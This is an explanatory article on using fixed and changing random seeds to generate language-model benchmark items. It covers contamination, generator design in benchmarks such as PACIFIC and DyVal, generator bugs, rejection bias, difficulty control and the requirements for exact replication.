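# Fixed and changing random seeds in generated benchmarks for language models

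## What a seeded test generator is and why benchmarks use one

A seeded test generator is a program that writes test questions for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The user enters a number, called the seed, and the program returns questions with their correct answers. It returns the same questions whenever it is given the same seed, so another researcher can repeat the test. Researchers build these generators largely because the usual kind of test, a fixed list of questions on a public web page, tends to end up in the text that developers train their models on. With a new seed, the program produces questions that probably weren't in that text.

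A benchmark is a standard test that researchers give to many models to compare their scores. Each item in a benchmark is a question with its correct answer or grading rule. The items in a static benchmark stay the same. Most famous benchmarks are static, including GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions across academic subjects).

### How a published test gets into training data

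Contamination is the presence of test material, or close relatives of it, in a model's training data. It can happen without anyone cheating, because developers collect text from much of the public web. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how people quickly copy a new benchmark into code repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets. A developer who removes the original file still takes in these copies. Some test material also gets in when developers train one model on the output of another.

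One well-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from public software projects on which most leading developers reported scores for a time. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that used GPT-5 to prompt three other models, for up to 15 turns per problem, and test what they had memorized. For some problems, all three reproduced either the original human-written fix or verbatim details of the problem statement. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test.

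The effect on a score is simple arithmetic. Suppose a model can really solve a share $p$ of questions of some kind, and has memorised the answers to a share $m$ of the test, regardless of which questions it could have solved anyway. Its expected score is then

$$m + (1-m)\,p = p + m(1-p).$$

A model that can solve half of such questions and has memorised 30% of the test will score about 65%, and a reader can't tell from that score how much of it is skill.

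The effect of leaked test material seems to depend on how many copies a model was trained on. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems. Up to ten copies made little difference to the scores, but around a hundred raised them to the maximum. When the researchers changed either the numbers or the wording of the problems, the scores fell back to almost zero. These models had at most 344 million parameters and could not do the mathematics, so the experiment isolates memorisation but leaves open what a large model might carry over from a leaked problem to a similar one. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports the same dependence on repetition for leaked answers to seven benchmarks, and also that a model can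 forget them as training continues. A stray copy may therefore do little, but popular benchmarks are the ones with many copies.

Xiao and Cheng (2026) measured the effect of leaked test questions on larger models in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. They analysed models with 7 billion parameters that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, and compared accuracy on the original wording with accuracy on paraphrases. After correcting for the difficulty of the paraphrases, they found that the leak raised accuracy by about 19 percentage points on average, with wide variation between models.

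The best argument for not worrying too much about contamination comes from the same study, which found that 47 public models ranked almost identically on original and paraphrased items (a rank correlation of 0.997). Presumably contamination, where present, had raised scores about equally. A leaked test may therefore be fine for someone who only wants to know which model is better. But these models were of the Llama 2 and Llama 3 generation, and the result depends on no model having had much more exposure to the test than the rest. When Xiao and Cheng put a deliberately contaminated model into the GSM8K ranking, it fell 10 places once they scored it on paraphrases.

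### Four responses

Organisers can hide the test by publishing only the questions, encrypting the files or keeping everything private. In their survey *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that outsiders then depend on a central evaluator for their scores and cannot easily study the errors or check the result. A milder measure is the canary string, a unique piece of text that organisers place in the test files so that developers can find the files and remove them from their training data. It works only if developers choose to do this.

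Another option is a regularly refreshed benchmark, where organisers add new questions at intervals and test each model only on those that appeared after its training data ends. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) takes its problems from programming contests and records the date of each. The dates revealed contamination in one DeepSeek coding model, released in September 2023, which did markedly worse on problems published after August 2023 than on earlier ones. But the supply of new questions is limited. LiveCodeBench had 612 problems from 16 months of contests, and only about 40 from the site LeetCode in each two-month window. New questions also need checking, and even careful checkers make mistakes. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, to replace SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's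 tasks were broken.

Detecting leaks afterwards would be the simplest remedy, since it leaves the test unchanged, but it has the least evidence of working. The direct method is to search the training data for test items, but Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, found that none of the top ten models on one leaderboard had disclosed its training data. Indirect methods look for traces in the model's behaviour, such as unusually high confidence in the exact wording of an item. Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on detection, tested three of the assumptions behind such methods, and found that the resulting detectors could do about as well as random guessing. Comparing original items with paraphrases, as Xiao and Cheng did, works better, but it caught none of the models that had trained on the paraphrases. A third set of newly generated,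 unpublished items did expose those models.

The remaining response is to generate the items by program. A generator is a program that turns a seed and some settings into test items and works out the answer to each. Once the program exists, producing a thousand more items takes almost no extra effort. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 100 generators, covering algebra, logic, graph theory and common games, among other things.

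A generator can only produce questions whose answers a program can compute or check, which excludes much of what people want from a language model. Chen and colleagues add that fixed rules may produce uniform items, and that developers can train on a public generator's output. The answers can also be wrong. In *Reasoning Core*, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) audited their own collection of 50 generators and several others, and found subtle mismatches between the problem a program had constructed, the text it printed and the answer it scored against. Still, only a seeded generator lets an organiser store an entire test as one number and replace the test by changing that number.

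### Seeds and pseudo-random numbers

A computer follows instructions exactly, so it cannot produce a random number the way rolling a die does. Programs instead use a pseudo-random number generator. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its glossary entry *pseudorandom number generator*, defines this as a deterministic process that takes one or more inputs called seeds and produces a sequence of values that appears random according to statistical tests. A seed is the number that starts the process, so it fixes every random choice that follows.

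The process can fit on a single line. One example, in a teaching notebook from the University of Colorado, multiplies the current number by 48,271, divides the result by 2,147,483,647 and keeps the remainder.

$$x_{n+1} = 48271\,x_n \bmod 2147483647$$

With a seed of 1, the first step gives 48,271 and the second gives 182,605,794. Dividing each result by 2,147,483,647 gives a fraction between 0 and 1, and the sequence begins 0.00002, 0.085, 0.601. Anyone who starts from 1 will get this same sequence, even though the numbers look random.

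Python uses a more elaborate algorithm, the Mersenne Twister, but the principle is the same. Cafiero (2025), in *Using the seed*, shows that setting the seed to 42 gives 0.639, 0.025 and 0.275 as the first three numbers, and that setting it to 42 again gives the same three.

### One template, 100,000 items

A template is a question with blanks for the generator to fill. Here is a simple one:

*A train travels a km/h for b hours, then c km more. How far has it gone?*

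Let $a$ and $c$ be whole numbers from 1 to 100, and $b$ a whole number from 1 to 10. That gives 100 × 10 × 100 = 100,000 different items, and the answer is always $ab + c$ kilometres. To fill the blanks, the generator draws three fractions. It multiplies the fractions for $a$ and $c$ by 100 and the one for $b$ by 10, then drops the decimals and adds 1 to each.

| Seed | Algorithm | Fractions | a | b | c | Answer |
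|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | Python's | 0.639, 0.025, 0.275 | 64 | 1 | 28 | 92 km |
| 1 | Python's | 0.134, 0.847, 0.764 | 14 | 9 | 77 | 203 km |
| 1 | Multiply and keep the remainder | 0.00002, 0.085, 0.601 | 1 | 1 | 61 | 62 km |

Seed 42 therefore produces a train that travels 64 km/h for 1 hours and then 28 km more. (The "1 hours" is a small defect in the template, typical of errors in generated text.) Seed 1 produces a train that travels 14 km/h for 9 hours and then 77 km more. One seed is enough for a whole test because the sequence continues. The next three fractions in seed 1's sequence give 26, 5 and 45, which produce an item with the answer 175.

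The table's last row shows why the seed alone does not identify an item. Seed 1 appears twice, with two different trains. A full description of an item has three parts:

$$\text{item} = G(\text{seed},\ \text{settings},\ \text{generator version})$$

The seed fixes the random draws. The settings fix what the generator draws from, such as the type of task, the difficulty and the ranges of the numbers. If $b$ could run to 20 instead of 10, seed 1 in Python would give 17 hours instead of 9, and an answer of 315. The version fixes the program itself, which sets the wording of the template, the order of filling the blanks, the rule for the answer and the algorithm behind the random numbers. The version matters even for code the benchmark's organisers did not write. Hettinger (2017) explained in *random.seed version=1 behavior* that Python's guarantee covers the fractions but not the function that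 turns them into whole numbers.

Published benchmarks use much the same notation. In *BeyondBench*, a suite of 44 generated reasoning tasks, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) write each generator as a function of parameters and a random seed. In *ArgGYM* (2026), which tests reasoning with arguments that later information can defeat, the task, difficulty level, two ordering rules and seed together determine each item within one pinned version of the benchmark.

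### The same test or a new one

An organiser with a generator must now decide which seed to use, and the two obvious policies pull against each other.

A fixed seed is one that the organiser reuses in every evaluation, so that all models get identical items and none gets an easier test. Anyone with the seed, the settings and the generator's version can reproduce the test. Hugging Face's *Reasoning Gym Environment*, the documentation for one way of running Reasoning Gym, opens with a call that requests ten leg-counting questions with seed 42. But a fixed seed always produces the same list of questions, so the result is as vulnerable to memorisation as any static benchmark. If the test contains 50 of the 100,000 train questions and those 50 get into training data, a model can score 100% from memory and still be unable to answer the other 99,950.

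A fresh seed is one that nobody has used before. If a model has memorised the 50 old items and the organiser uses a fresh seed to draw 50 from the 100,000 possible items, the expected number of old items among them is 50 × 50 / 100,000, or 0.025. Memorising the old answers therefore barely helps, though learning the template still might. But changing the items also makes scores harder to compare. If one model scored 81% in spring and another scores 78% on new items in autumn, the second may be the weaker model, or its train problems may have been harder. Al-Lawati and colleagues make this complaint about all benchmarks that keep changing, arguing that a "shifting target" gives no steady baseline for progress over time.

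Replication can mean two things, so the choice between a fixed and a changing seed is not simply a choice between replication and protection against memorisation. Exact replication means running the evaluation again on identical items under the same conditions. It checks a reported number and can uncover a scoring bug or an invented result. Statistical replication means reaching the same conclusion, within stated error, on new items from the same generator. It checks whether the conclusion holds for train questions in general or only for the 50 on the test.

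Exact replication needs the old items, so it conflicts with fresh seeds, but statistical replication requires a fresh seed. Xiao and Cheng did something close to statistical replication, although their new items were generated equivalents of published questions and did not come from one seeded program. Individual scores could change on the new items, but the new ranking of their 47 models correlated at 0.972 with the ranking on the originals.

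An organiser can partly resolve the conflict over exact replication by keeping a seed private while testing models and publishing it afterwards. Others can then regenerate that round's items and check its scores, while the next round uses a new seed.

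## How a seed becomes a test item with a known answer

The train template has three blanks and one formula, so its generator can fill the blanks and compute the answer almost instantly. Harder kinds of question require more complex programs, but most generators follow the same six steps. Here are the steps for a Sudoku generator.

1. Sample the settings. The organiser chooses some of them, such as the difficulty level, and the seed decides the rest.
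2. Build a hidden structure. For Sudoku this is a full grid that obeys the rules.
3. Compute the answer. In Sudoku the full grid already is the answer, but in most tasks the program has to work it out from the structure.
4. Write the question. The program blanks out some cells and prints the others.
5. Check that the item is valid. A solver confirms that only one full grid fits the printed clues.
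6. Reject bad draws and try again.

*Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) uses this design for several kinds of grid puzzle. Its generator goes through the cells once, in random order. It removes each cell, runs the solver, and puts the cell back if a second solution has appeared. If it runs out of cells before reaching the target number of blanks, it discards the grid and starts with a new one.

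The checks depend on the task. The generators in *MindTopo* (2026), a spatial reasoning benchmark, reject ambiguous or unsolvable scenes and, when the task requires it, confirm that the relevant objects are visible to the model. They also store the seed and settings with every item.

The programmer decides how much a new seed changes. In *AgentLTL* (2026), which tests whether AI agents follow a set procedure, one parameter is the seed's last digit plus one, so seeds 3 and 13 give it the same value.

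### PACIFIC: chains of small instructions

*PACIFIC* (Dreyfuss, Abu Nassar and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that tests whether a model can work out what code does without running it. The generator builds tests from 22 small instructions, each of which takes a number or text and returns a number or text. It picks a starting input and chains instructions together, so that each works on the output of the one before.

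Two rules limit the generator's choices. The first is that each instruction must accept the type of data the previous one returns. After an instruction that returns text, for example, the generator can pick any of the 12 instructions that accept text, but not "find the next prime number". The second rule steers the length of the output towards a target, which the organiser sets in characters for text and in binary digits for numbers. The generator tracks the length so far and picks the next instruction based on whether it lengthens or shortens its input. Within these rules, the seed determines the generator's random choices.

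Here is a chain of three instructions from the PACIFIC list, with a starting input of 20 and a target length of 3.

| Step | Instruction | Output | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 20 | 5 binary digits |
| 1 | Give the next perfect square | 25 | 5 binary digits |
| 2 | Write the number in Roman numerals | XXV | 3 characters |
| 3 | Replace each letter with the one before it | WWU | 3 characters |

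The generator gets the answers by running reference code for each instruction. For step 1, the code takes the square root of 20 (about 4.47), rounds it up to 5 and squares that. The model receives the number 20 and the three instructions, and must report all three outputs. A program then compares them with 25, XXV and WWU, so scoring needs no human or AI judge. With a target length of 10, the length rule would have favoured a different last step, such as repeating the text three times, which gives the nine-character XXVXXVXXV.

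A mistake carries forward. A model that answers 36 at step 1 goes on to XXXVI and WWWUH, and gets all three steps wrong.

Dreyfuss and colleagues generated 15 benchmarks, one for each combination of five chain lengths (3, 5, 8, 10 and 15 instructions) and three target output lengths (3, 5 and 10). Each benchmark had 99 samples, 33 each in Python, Java and C++, for a total of 1,485. They used one fixed seed and tested six models from 2024 and 2025. The share of items on which a model got every step right fell as the chains grew longer, and fell further when the outputs were longer too. In the hardest configuration, almost all the models scored 0%, and the best scored 28%. Newer models would presumably fail as badly only on longer chains, which the generator can produce.

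So the two settings do control difficulty. Dreyfuss and colleagues also conclude that combining instructions is a bottleneck in itself, because Claude Sonnet 4 got more than 65% of individual instructions right but completed no chains in the hardest configuration. However, accumulated errors on individual steps would be enough to explain this result. If a model gets each step right 65% of the time, independently, it will complete a chain of 15 with probability $0.65^{15}$, or about 0.2%.

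### DyVal: random graphs

An older design, from 2023, starts from a picture of how the parts of a problem depend on each other. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DyVal*, generated items from random directed acyclic graphs, which are sets of points joined by arrows that never lead back to where they started. They write the process as

$$\text{item} = F(G(C)).$$

$C$ stands for the constraints, which keep the problem legal (no division by zero, for instance) and set its complexity. The algorithm $G$ builds a random graph within those constraints, and the description function $F$ turns the graph into English.

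In the arithmetic task, the graph is a tree. Each point at the bottom holds a whole number from 1 to 10, and each point above holds an operation, such as adding or taking a square root. The program calculates the values from the bottom up. The description function then writes one sentence per point and asks for the value of the top point. One example sets aaa to 9, aab to 3 and aad to 4. It defines aac as the sum of aaa and aab, aae as the square root of aad, and aaf as aac minus aae. The answer is 12 − 2 = 10. The sentences can come in any order, so the model may have to work out where to start.

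Zhu and colleagues defined four levels of complexity by the tree's depth and its width, which is the number of inputs to each operation. The accuracies below are for GPT-4 when each sentence came after the sentences it depended on.

| Level | Depth | Width | Operations | Possible trees | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 600 | 98% |
| D2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.16 million | 94% |
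| D3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1.3 trillion | 86% |
| D4 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 28 trillion | 79% |

The number of possible trees follows from a formula in the same paper. With $k$ operations to choose from, $n$ possible numbers, $m$ operation points and $\ell$ points at the bottom, two random trees are identical with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{k^{m}\,n^{\ell}}.$$

For D4 arithmetic, with $k=6$, $n=10$, $m=7$ and $\ell=8$, this comes to about $3.6 \times 10^{-14}$. (Zhu and colleagues give $10^{-15}$, which doesn't match their formula, but both are negligible.) For D1, which they don't work out, it is 1 in 600. Their test sets had 500 items each, so a D1 set would contain only about 340 different trees, and more than half of the items from a new seed would repeat trees from the old set. Whether a generator can produce practically endless new items therefore depends on its settings.

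### Grading criteria from the same data

PACIFIC and DyVal both produce answers that a program can compare with the model's. Grading an analysis of scientific data instead requires a list of criteria, usually called a rubric, because a good analysis has many intermediate results. A rubric written for one data set can't be used to grade an analysis of data generated from another seed.

PARAMETR-Bench, a 2026 framework for testing AI agents on physics data, gets around this by having the generator fill in the rubric. In one task, the agent must estimate how fast the universe is expanding. The generator invents a set of galaxies, gives each a redshift (the amount by which its light has shifted towards red), and produces the measurements an astronomer would see. The task's author has written a template for a criterion, called a metarubric, with blanks for the galaxy's name, its redshift and the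 range of acceptable answers. The generator fills the blanks from the same table of numbers it used to make the measurements. In one finished criterion, the galaxy is GID075008, its redshift is 0.02978, and the agent's answer must fall between 0.02928 and 0.03028. A different seed produces different galaxies and therefore different criteria.

A language model judge then marks each criterion as passed or failed. The weights apply to the metarubrics, so redshifts count for the same amount whether a data set has 30 galaxies or three.

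Criteria about values still work when an agent finds an unexpected method. In one particle-physics task, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked out the detector's layout from the data and never opened the image that showed it. But these criteria need a judge, which can make mistakes that PACIFIC's plain comparison avoids. *AgentLTL* needs no judge because it simulates the whole procedure in advance. Its generator logs, in order, every tool call that a correct agent would make, and turns the log into formal rules that a program can check. This requires a task with a prescribed procedure, which much scientific analysis lacks.

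### A bug reaches every seed

Errors in a static benchmark's answer key are often isolated, and a reviewer can correct one without changing the others. A mistake in a generator produces wrong answers whenever the same conditions arise, whatever the seed.

One of PACIFIC's plain-language instructions tells the model to divide a number by 118, take the remainder $i$ and name the $i$-th element of the periodic table, counting from one. If the remainder is 0, there is no such element, and the benchmark counts whatever the reference code returns as correct. This should happen about once in 118 uses, so a reviewer who reads 50 uses has a 65% chance of never seeing it. Another instruction is garbled and asks the model to "add multiply by 7 and add 3". Neither mistake affected the published scores, because Dreyfuss and colleagues showed the models the code and asked for its output even if the code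 was wrong. Showing the code makes such bugs harmless only when the benchmark is testing the ability to read code.

A new seed doesn't help here. Statistical replication repeats the bug along with everything else, so two seeds can agree closely and both be wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring a generator's correctness as the average agreement between its answers and those of an oracle, meaning a source of true answers:

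$$\text{Correctness} = \mathbb{E}\big[S(Y_i,\ O(X_i))\big]$$

Here $X_i$ is a set of generated questions, $Y_i$ the generator's answers, $O$ the oracle and $S$ the scoring rule. The difficulty is finding an oracle. A human expert can check a sample, and a separately written solver can check every item, but the solver normally reads the internal structure rather than the printed question. It will therefore catch a Sudoku with two solutions but miss a rule with a word left out. That fits the mismatches Sileo and colleagues found in their audit. PARAMETR-Bench has a similar weakness, since a mistake in its generator affects both the data and the criteria.

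### What rejection does to the mix of items

Rejecting bad draws costs time. *Anchor* (2026), which generates tasks for AI agents, discarded 732 sets of parameters to get 300 valid tasks. Rejection can also change what the test contains. Suppose a generator picks a setting $s$ with probability $P(s)$, and a share $a(s)$ of the draws with that setting pass the checks. If it goes back to the first step after every failure, the share of accepted items with setting $s$ is

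$$P(s \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{P(s)\,a(s)}{\sum_t P(t)\,a(t)}.$$

If the generator picks two puzzle types equally often, but 90% of the draws pass for one type and only 10% for the other, the first type will make up 90% of the finished test. A model's average score will then mostly measure its skill at the puzzles that were easy to generate.

In practice, pass rates differ between difficulty levels, and not always in the expected direction. *Anchor* discarded about five parameter sets for each easy task it kept, compared with 1.5 for each medium task and 2.8 for each hard one. A generator that redrew the difficulty level after each failure would have produced too few easy tasks.

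The usual remedy is to keep the setting and redraw everything else until an item passes. This preserves the mix of settings, but the items that pass within a setting may still be unusual. For example, a grid that stays solvable with very few clues is not typical. *INDUCTION* (2026), a benchmark in which models look for logical formulas that fit a set of examples, tracks how often generation fails for each kind of formula, so that the kinds that are easy to generate don't become overrepresented. *An Efficient and Uniform CSP Solution Generator Generator* (2026) sets the strictest standard, requiring every valid solution to be equally likely. Discarding invalid draws meets this standard if the original draws are uniform, but it becomes slow when most of them fail.

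Matching rules can skew the mix even when the generator rejects nothing. In PACIFIC, five of the ten instructions that accept a number return text, but only two of the twelve that accept text return a number. If a generator chose evenly among the instructions that fit, ignoring length, about three quarters of the intermediate results in long chains would be text.

Organisers sometimes change the mix of answers on purpose. One DyVal task asks whether a path leads from one point of a graph to another. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered "True" every time, so its score of 64% at the easiest level was the share of items whose correct answer was "True". When Zhu and colleagues discarded items until true and false were equally common, its score fell to 50%, while GPT-4's went from 85.3% to 84.5%. The gap between the models grew from 21 points to 35, although neither model had changed. The balanced version is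 surely the better test of reasoning, but readers need to know which version produced a score.

### Same settings, different difficulty

Items generated with the same settings can differ in difficulty. Seed 42's train item takes a single addition, because the train travels at its first speed for only 1 hour, while seed 1's is harder because it also takes a multiplication (14 × 9 + 77). An item at DyVal's easiest level can be 2 + 3 or the square root of 7, which the model must give to within 0.01%.

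Even a change of wording may affect a model's score. *Addressing Data Leakage in HumanEval Using Combinatorial Test Design* (Bradbury and More, 2024) turned ten programming problems into templates and made five versions of the set, meant to be equally hard. One version might use "numbers" and a "threshold" where another had "measurements" and a "minimum distance". Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed between 72.2% and 95.8% of the tests, depending on the version. With ten problems, one bad result can move the score by 10 points, so much of this variation could be noise. But three of the four models did worst on the same version, which suggests that it was harder for them. The fourth, Llama 3.1, had its second-best score on that version.

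Chen and colleagues propose a measure for this problem, which they call stability:

$$\text{Stability} = \operatorname{Var}\big(\Psi(D_i)\big)$$

$D_i$ is the set of items from the $i$-th draw and $\Psi$ is a function that measures its complexity. Despite the name, a lower value is better, because it means different seeds give tests of similar complexity.

For the train template, let $\Psi$ be the average number of calculations per item that a solver can't skip. An item needs one calculation if the speed or the number of hours is 1, which happens in 10.9% of cases, and two otherwise. The variance for a single item is 0.109 × 0.891, or about 0.097. For a test of 50 items, the variance of the average is a fiftieth of that, about 0.002, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.04 calculations. By this measure the template is very stable, and a long test evens out most of the difference between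 easy and hard items. But the measure treats 14 × 10 and 14 × 9 as equally hard, which few people would accept. The result is only as good as the choice of $\Psi$, and Chen and colleagues concede that existing complexity measures tend to work in one domain and not in others.

A puzzle's size is often a poor measure of its difficulty. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) set the difficulty levels in *NOLLI*, a set of 15 English and Korean puzzle types, by adjusting each generator until a reference model, Gemini 3 Flash, solved about 75% of the easy items, 50% of the medium ones and 25% of the hard ones. In 7 of the 15 types, the most natural measure of size did not grow from easy to hard. Every Sudoku grid was 9 × 9, for example, and only the number of clues differed. In a task about Korean family relations, the chain of relations shrank from four or five links in the easy items to two or three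 in the hard ones, while accuracy fell from 77% to 31%. The hard items had far more irrelevant dialogue and more terms that are easy to confuse.

Other benchmarks measure how much work a solution takes. *LongReasonArena* (2025) counts the lines of code that a reference program executes. *ClassicLogic* (2026) accepts a puzzle at a given level only if a solver limited to techniques up to that level can finish it. Both measures are more convincing than size, but they describe the effort of one method, and a language model may use another.

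Measuring difficulty by accuracy avoids that objection but ties difficulty to one model. The order of NOLLI's levels still held fairly well for other models, with accuracy falling from easy to hard in 255 of 300 combinations of model and task. When Choi and colleagues generated new items for eight tasks at three levels each, the order held in all eight tasks. The reference model's accuracy stayed within its target band in 20 of the 24 cases and missed by at most 7 points in the others. This is good evidence that a carefully tuned generator keeps its approximate difficulty from seed to seed, although the check covered only six of the 15 puzzle types.

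### Abilities that resist parameters

A generator needs an author who can list what varies and a program that can compute how the answer depends on it. Tasks such as deciding which experiment to run next or noticing that an assumption is wrong don't divide into listed variables and a computable answer. If an author planted flaws in the data, such as a badly calibrated instrument, to check whether the model notices them, the flaws would come from a list the author had written, and a model could learn that list.

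When a benchmark tests factual knowledge, a program can rearrange the facts but can't make new ones. For example, NOLLI can generate any number of family trees, but the Korean words for relatives stay the same.

It is also difficult to make test items read naturally. Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to turn the arithmetic item about aaa and aab into a realistic story. It produced a warehouse problem in which four special crates, when stacked, take up the space of two. The answer is still 10, but the story gives the square root of 4, so the item no longer tests that step. Zhu and colleagues left such rewriting for later work because they had no reliable way to check it. Chen and colleagues cite a human review of another test, LatestEval, which uses reading questions written by language models. The review found that about 10% of the items were unfaithful to the source text or impossible to answer.

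## What exact replication requires beyond a fixed seed

Exact replication requires regenerating the same items and then getting the same score from the same model. These steps can fail separately. Careful programming is almost enough to ensure that the items match. The score also depends on the computers that run the model, which outsiders can't control when a company hosts it.

### Regenerating the same items

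An update to the random-number library can change an item just as an edit to the template can. The documentation for Python's *random* module guarantees the same fractions from the same seed only with a compatible seeding method, which the developers promise to keep if they add a new one. It makes no such guarantee for shuffling a list. The train generator would therefore produce the same items after an upgrade, because it calculates its whole numbers from the fractions itself, but a generator that shuffles answer options might not.

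NumPy is a numerical library that many generators use. For about a decade, its developers guaranteed identical random numbers in every version. Kern (2018), in *NEP 19*, proposed ending the guarantee because it kept out faster and more accurate algorithms, and because anyone who needs an exact repeat can install the old version. Under NumPy's *Compatibility policy*, the same seed now gives the same numbers only for the same sequence of calls, on the same build of the library, in the same environment and on the same machine. Even asking for five numbers at once may give different values from asking for one number five times, though the developers say this rarely matters in practice. They have also frozen the old interface, RandomState, and won't even correct its errors. RandomState is therefore the safer choice for a generator that has to last, but it can still produce different numbers on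 different machines.

A generator's output can change even when the seed is fixed and no software has been upgraded. A Python set is a collection without a fixed order, and when it contains text, the order can differ each time the program starts. A generator that turns a set of names into a list and picks the third may therefore choose Ana in one run and Ben in the next. Sorting the names first prevents this. The order varies because Python's built-in hash function, which turns text into a number, by default does so differently in each new process. *Energy Vision--Language--Action* (2026), a benchmark on managing energy use in homes, reports that parts of its code used this function to derive the seeds themselves, so two identical runs could start from different seeds. A hash function that gives the same result in every process solves this problem.

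Rounding differences between machines are usually too small to matter, but they can change which puzzles a generator accepts. If a solver's result falls very close to a threshold, one computer may keep a puzzle that another discards. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of models that watch video, found that a solver meant to be deterministic did not give bit-for-bit identical results on different machines. A time limit on the solver would be riskier, since a slow computer could reject puzzles that a fast one accepts.

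The settings can also change without the user noticing. BeyondBench, by Srivastava and colleagues, fits each problem to the model's output limit. If a problem would need more than 85% of the limit, the program repeatedly cuts its size by a fifth until it fits. One cut would turn a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle into an eight-disk one. Two models with different output limits can therefore get different items from the same seed and starting settings.

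Exact replication is perhaps most fragile when the generator includes a language model. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026) uses one to invent the scientific setting, file structure and variables of each data repository. Regenerating those items exactly requires the model to produce identical text, which is harder than reproducing the output of a generator without a language model.

### One random stream or one seed per item

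With seed 42, the generator produced an item about a train that travels for "1 hours". A programmer might fix this by making the generator redraw the number of hours whenever it is 1. Only one item in ten has the defect, but the fix can change other items too. Here are the first three items from seed 42 in Python, before and after the fix.

| Item | Before the fix | Answer | After the fix | Answer |
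|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 km/h for 1 hours, then 28 km | 92 km | 64 km/h for 3 hours, then 23 km | 215 km |
| 2 | 23 km/h for 8 hours, then 68 km | 252 km | 74 km/h for 7 hours, then 90 km | 608 km |
| 3 | 90 km/h for 1 hours, then 43 km | 133 km | 9 km/h for 5 hours, then 3 km | 48 km |

Item 2 changed even though nothing was wrong with it, because all the items take their fractions from one stream. The redraw in item 1 used the fraction that would have set its final distance. This shifted every later draw by one place, so every later item is different. Skipping an item, reordering the tasks, or splitting the work between processors that share the stream has the same effect.

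The remedy is to give each item its own seed. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested how well models that read images cope with noise, blur and other distortions. Their questions come from existing benchmarks, so the seeds control only the distortions, but the method works equally well for generated questions. Item number $i$ gets the seed

$$s_i = (1234 \times 1000003 + i) \bmod 2^{32}.$$

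The seed is 1,234,003,702 for item 0 and 1,234,003,759 for item 57. Taking the remainder after division by $2^{32}$ (4,294,967,296) keeps seeds within 32 bits and does not change these two values. The large multiplier makes tests with different base seeds unlikely to share item seeds. A base seed of 1235 would start at 1,235,003,705, so the two tests would share seeds only if they had more than a million items. With this arrangement, the "1 hours" fix would have changed only the defective items.

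Consecutive seeds are safe only if the algorithm scrambles them well. With the one-line generator that multiplies by 48,271, every seed from 1 to 444 gives a first fraction below 0.01, so a test built from those seeds would have 444 trains in a row travelling at 1 km/h. Python's algorithm scrambles them better, giving first fractions of 0.134, 0.956 and 0.238 for seeds 1, 2 and 3.

If each item's seed is based on its position in the list, inserting an item near the start changes the seed of every item after it. *Have I Seen Enough?* avoids this by deriving each seed from the item's identifier, so an item stays the same however many others come before it. *InfiniteScienceGym* similarly derives seeds from file names, using SHA-256, a standard function that gives the same result on every computer.

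### Checking the items with a hash

SHA-256 also provides the simplest check on a regenerated test. It turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, called a hash, and changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different hash. If an organiser publishes the hash of the items, a replicator can regenerate them, compute the hash and compare the two. If the hashes match, the files are identical for all practical purposes. It helps to hash each item separately as well, so that a replicator who finds a mismatch can see which items changed.

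*Dungeon and Visibility World Generator* (2026) tested a generator for exact replication by making worlds from six configurations, six times each, with the last run in a fresh Python process. Excluding the recorded generation time, which differs between runs, each world matched its first version byte for byte. The fresh process matters because a hash function that changes every time Python starts would pass any test within a single process. The test used only one software environment, so it doesn't show whether the worlds would still match after upgrades or on other platforms.

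*Correct Now, Insufficient Later* (2026) publishes its seed with one hash for the questions and another for the answers. Separate hashes are useful because a corrected answer rule can leave every question unchanged. The paper notes that its checksums are not a trusted timestamp, which matters if the organiser keeps the seed secret until after the test. A replicator who can't regenerate the items can't rebuild them from a hash. Most text benchmarks are small enough for the organiser to store the finished items too, and then exact replication doesn't depend on the generator.

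### Why the same prompt gets different answers

Once the items match, the replicator gives them to the model. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software picks one. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the model should give the same answer every time.

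At higher temperatures, the model chooses tokens at random, using a seed separate from the generator's. Saxena and colleagues list three seeds: 42 for selecting the questions, 1234 for the distortions, and 42 again for the models that had to sample tokens at random. If a paper reports only "seed 42", readers can't tell which of these steps it applies to.

Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical answers because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. Many models run in a number format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 and 0.0016 gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding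 0.0027 again leaves 1. A difference like this can change which token is most probable. In one of their examples, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two answers diverged from that token on.

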